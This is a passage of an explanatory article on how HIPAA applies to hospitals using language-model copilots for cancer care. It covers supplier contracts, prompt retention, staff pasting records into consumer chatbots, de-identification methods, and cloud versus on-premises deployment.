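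HHS does not appear to have announced a penalty for sending patient records to a language model. Its recent enforcement has focused on more basic failures, especially by organizations that never analyzed their security risks. A hospital that adds a copilot without updating its risk analysis makes the same mistake.

### What "HIPAA compliant" means

In OpenAI's account of Color's copilot, Color's chief executive praises OpenAI's "HIPAA-compliant data protection standards". The government does not certify products as HIPAA-compliant, and HHS does not accept private certifications as proof that an organization follows the Security Rule.

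A supplier that calls its product "HIPAA compliant" may mean that it will sign a business associate agreement, that an outside auditor has examined its security, or only that it encrypts data. Each is useful to know, but none makes every hospital use of the product lawful. The agreement may cover the supplier's programming interface but not its consumer app, or text but not a web search feature. A hospital can also misuse a well-protected product by giving every employee access to every chart.

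A buyer should ask which services the business associate agreement covers, where the data go, who can read them, and when the supplier deletes them. The answers won't show how often the copilot misses a test.

### When clinicians' edits improve the product

OpenAI's account also says that clinicians' edits to Color's drafts help "refine future iterations", without explaining how. If Alder's doctor changes "HER2-negative" to "HER2 pending", the correction could help the company fix a recurring fault. But the correction can be understood only alongside the record the model misread, which contains protected health information.

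Using edits to improve the hospital's own copilot fits fairly well within health care operations, which include quality improvement and need no patient authorization. Using them to train a product for other customers is harder to justify, because the company is then working for itself. Under HIPAA, a contract can allow some uses for a business associate's "proper management and administration", but lawyers disagree about whether that includes product development. If the hospital gets a discount in exchange for the records, HHS might also treat this as a sale of patient information, which generally requires each patient's authorization.

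The company can avoid much of this by removing identifying details first, but only if the contract allows it to use patient records for that purpose. A narrower approach is to record what a case taught the company without keeping the patient's data. For example, Color could rewrite its ambiguous question about stage III disease without keeping any patient's chart.

If a company trains a model on identifiable patient records, it can delete the files when the contract ends, but it may be unable to remove one patient's influence from the model without retraining it. Models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so the hospital should settle how to handle this before any training begins.

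### How long the supplier keeps prompts

A prompt for Alder's plan may contain most of her record. Suppliers often keep prompts and answers for a while to investigate misuse, though some let business customers choose to have nothing kept. HIPAA sets no general time limit, so a supplier may keep prompts for as long as the contract permits, provided it protects them.

A court order may also override a supplier's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a federal court hearing a copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers with a zero-retention agreement, and OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September. The episode gives hospitals a reason to prefer agreements under which the supplier never stores the prompt.

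Deleting everything, though, would make clinical errors harder to investigate. If Alder's plan is wrong, investigators will want to know what the model received, which model version produced the draft and what the surgeon changed. The hospital can keep that history in its own secured system and have the supplier keep nothing.

### Records in consumer chatbots

An employee who pastes Alder's pathology report into a personal chatbot account has probably disclosed her information unlawfully, because the hospital has no contract with the supplier for that account. Turning off training on conversations does not change this, and neither does deleting her name if the text still contains her record number or biopsy date.

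If staff enter patient records into an unapproved tool, the hospital must assess whether it has to report a breach, often without knowing what the supplier kept. It may never learn of the disclosure. Such disclosures could easily happen, since cancer program staff reported the use of unapproved tools in the ACCC survey, though not everyone who used one necessarily entered patient records. A ban is unlikely to work well if the approved software is slow or missing. Hospitals are more likely to prevent these disclosures if they block personal accounts on work computers and provide a tool under contract that does the same job.

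HIPAA does not forbid patients from sharing their own records, but it generally does not protect the copy that a consumer service receives. Federal Trade Commission rules and state privacy laws may apply instead. *Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions* (Flinn, 2026) describes Joel Granoff, a health care consultant who gave ChatGPT his biopsy chart and imaging reports because he doubted his doctor's advice to watch and wait.

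Patients are likely to share more records this way. In July 2026, OpenAI began letting American adults connect medical records to ChatGPT, Flinn reports. The new federal rule will also require hospitals to send electronic records to a patient's chosen health app for free, according to Pennic.

### Two ways to de-identify a record

HIPAA's privacy limits no longer apply once a record is de-identified. Section 164.514 offers two methods.

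The first method is safe harbor, which requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifiers relating to the patient and to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The identifiers include names, record numbers, full-face photographs, most locations smaller than a state, and every date tied to the patient except the year. Ages over 89 become "90 or older". The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

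These removals matter because ordinary facts can identify people when combined. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that ZIP code, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle later put the figure at 63%. Safe harbor removes the exact birth date and usually the last two digits of the ZIP code, but leaves the diagnosis, treatments and birth year. Alder would be hard to find among 54-year-olds with breast cancer in a large state, but someone might be able to identify a 34-year-old with a rare sarcoma in Wyoming.

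The second method is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical training concludes that the risk of identification is "very small", given who will receive the data and what else they could reasonably obtain, and documents the reasons. The expert can allow useful details such as dates to remain. HIPAA sets no numerical threshold for "very small", and the conclusion can stop being true as other data become public.

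Free text is hard to de-identify under either method. A note may mention that Alder teaches at the only school in her town, and a search for names or numbers won't catch that. If software finds 99% of identifiers and misses the rest at random, about 87% of long records with 200 identifiers would retain at least one (1 − 0.99^200).

Genomic data are also hard to de-identify. Many people share Alder's harmful BRCA1 mutation, but only an identical twin would share her full DNA sequence. In 2013, Melissa Gymrek and colleagues identified nearly 50 anonymous research participants using DNA sequences, genealogy websites and other public information. Safe harbor does not list DNA sequences, and it is unclear whether its catch-all for "unique" characteristics covers them. A hospital should get an expert's determination before sending out a full sequence as de-identified data.

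Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, by contrast, a record with a code in place of the name is still personal data for a hospital that can link it to the patient. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the same record might not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to make that link.

### Three ways to run the copilot

HIPAA permits a hospital to send full records to a supplier under contract, send de-identified text, or run a model on its own machines.

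| | Privacy gain | What remains exposed | Clinical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's cloud under contract | Legal limits on use, with duties to secure data and report breaches | Full records leave the hospital | Little loss of information, but the supplier may change or withdraw the model |
| De-identified text sent out | The supplier should not know who the patient is | Missed identifiers and rare combinations of facts | Missing dates and details can cause errors |
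| Model on the hospital's machines | Records need not leave the hospital | Weak local security and misuse by staff | A smaller or compressed model may draft worse plans |

A cloud contract preserves the most clinical information and gives the hospital access to the strongest models. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* (Nahm, Yin and colleagues, 2026) objects mainly that such a contract makes the hospital dependent on the supplier's policies and prices, and that suppliers retire models within months. The hospital has to test the copilot again each time a model is replaced.

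De-identified text suits research and software testing better than Alder's care. In the UCSF study, some corrections were needed only because of the format of the de-identified data. Without exact dates, a copilot cannot tell whether her HER2 test has been pending for two days or five weeks. The hospital could replace dates with the number of days since her biopsy, preferably with an expert's approval, and use a random code to return the draft to her chart. But if the software fails to remove her name and the hospital has no contract with the supplier, the hospital may have to report a breach, so a contract is sensible even for text that should be anonymous.

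Running the model locally is most attractive to hospitals with good technical staff. They can keep the same version for as long as they like and don't have to let any outside company see the records. But if a vendor's technicians can open patient data while maintaining the system, that vendor is a business associate too.

The hardware can be cheap. Nahm and colleagues estimate that a workstation costing roughly $2,000 to $3,500 can run models with 14 to 33 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They put cloud subscriptions at $30 to $60 per user per month, so four clinicians would pay about $2,900 to $5,800 over two years. The comparison leaves out the cost of staff to secure, update and test the local system, which could easily exceed the cost of the computer.

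Their memory estimates also look too low for the largest models. They list Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, at 40 to 60 gigabytes after compression to four bits per parameter. Only 41 billion parameters are active at a time, but the computer normally has to hold all of them in memory. At half a byte each, they take up about 340 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary workstation has.

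Compression can also reduce accuracy. According to Nahm and colleagues, the loss is usually small for writing notes and may be larger for diagnostic reasoning. They advise hospitals to test the exact compressed version they will use. A small local model may be good enough for a limited task, such as the second opinions that two laptop models gave the Mainz tumor board. It is riskier for first drafts of treatment plans. If its drafts were wrong for 12 patients in 100 instead of eight, and clinicians accepted 35% of wrong drafts, they would accept about 1.4 more wrong drafts per 100 patients.

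Keeping records on a local machine does not by itself make them private. In 2025, the Office for Civil Rights settled with Vision Upright MRI, a small California imaging provider, after an intruder accessed a server holding the scans of 21,778 people. The provider had never carried out a risk analysis.

For drafting Alder's plan, a cloud service that works under a strict contract and doesn't store prompts seems the best choice for most hospitals today. A hospital with strong security and a large local model could reasonably use that model instead. It can first compare the two systems by running the same past cases through both. Clinicians who don't know which system wrote each draft would then count the missing tests and wrong treatments.
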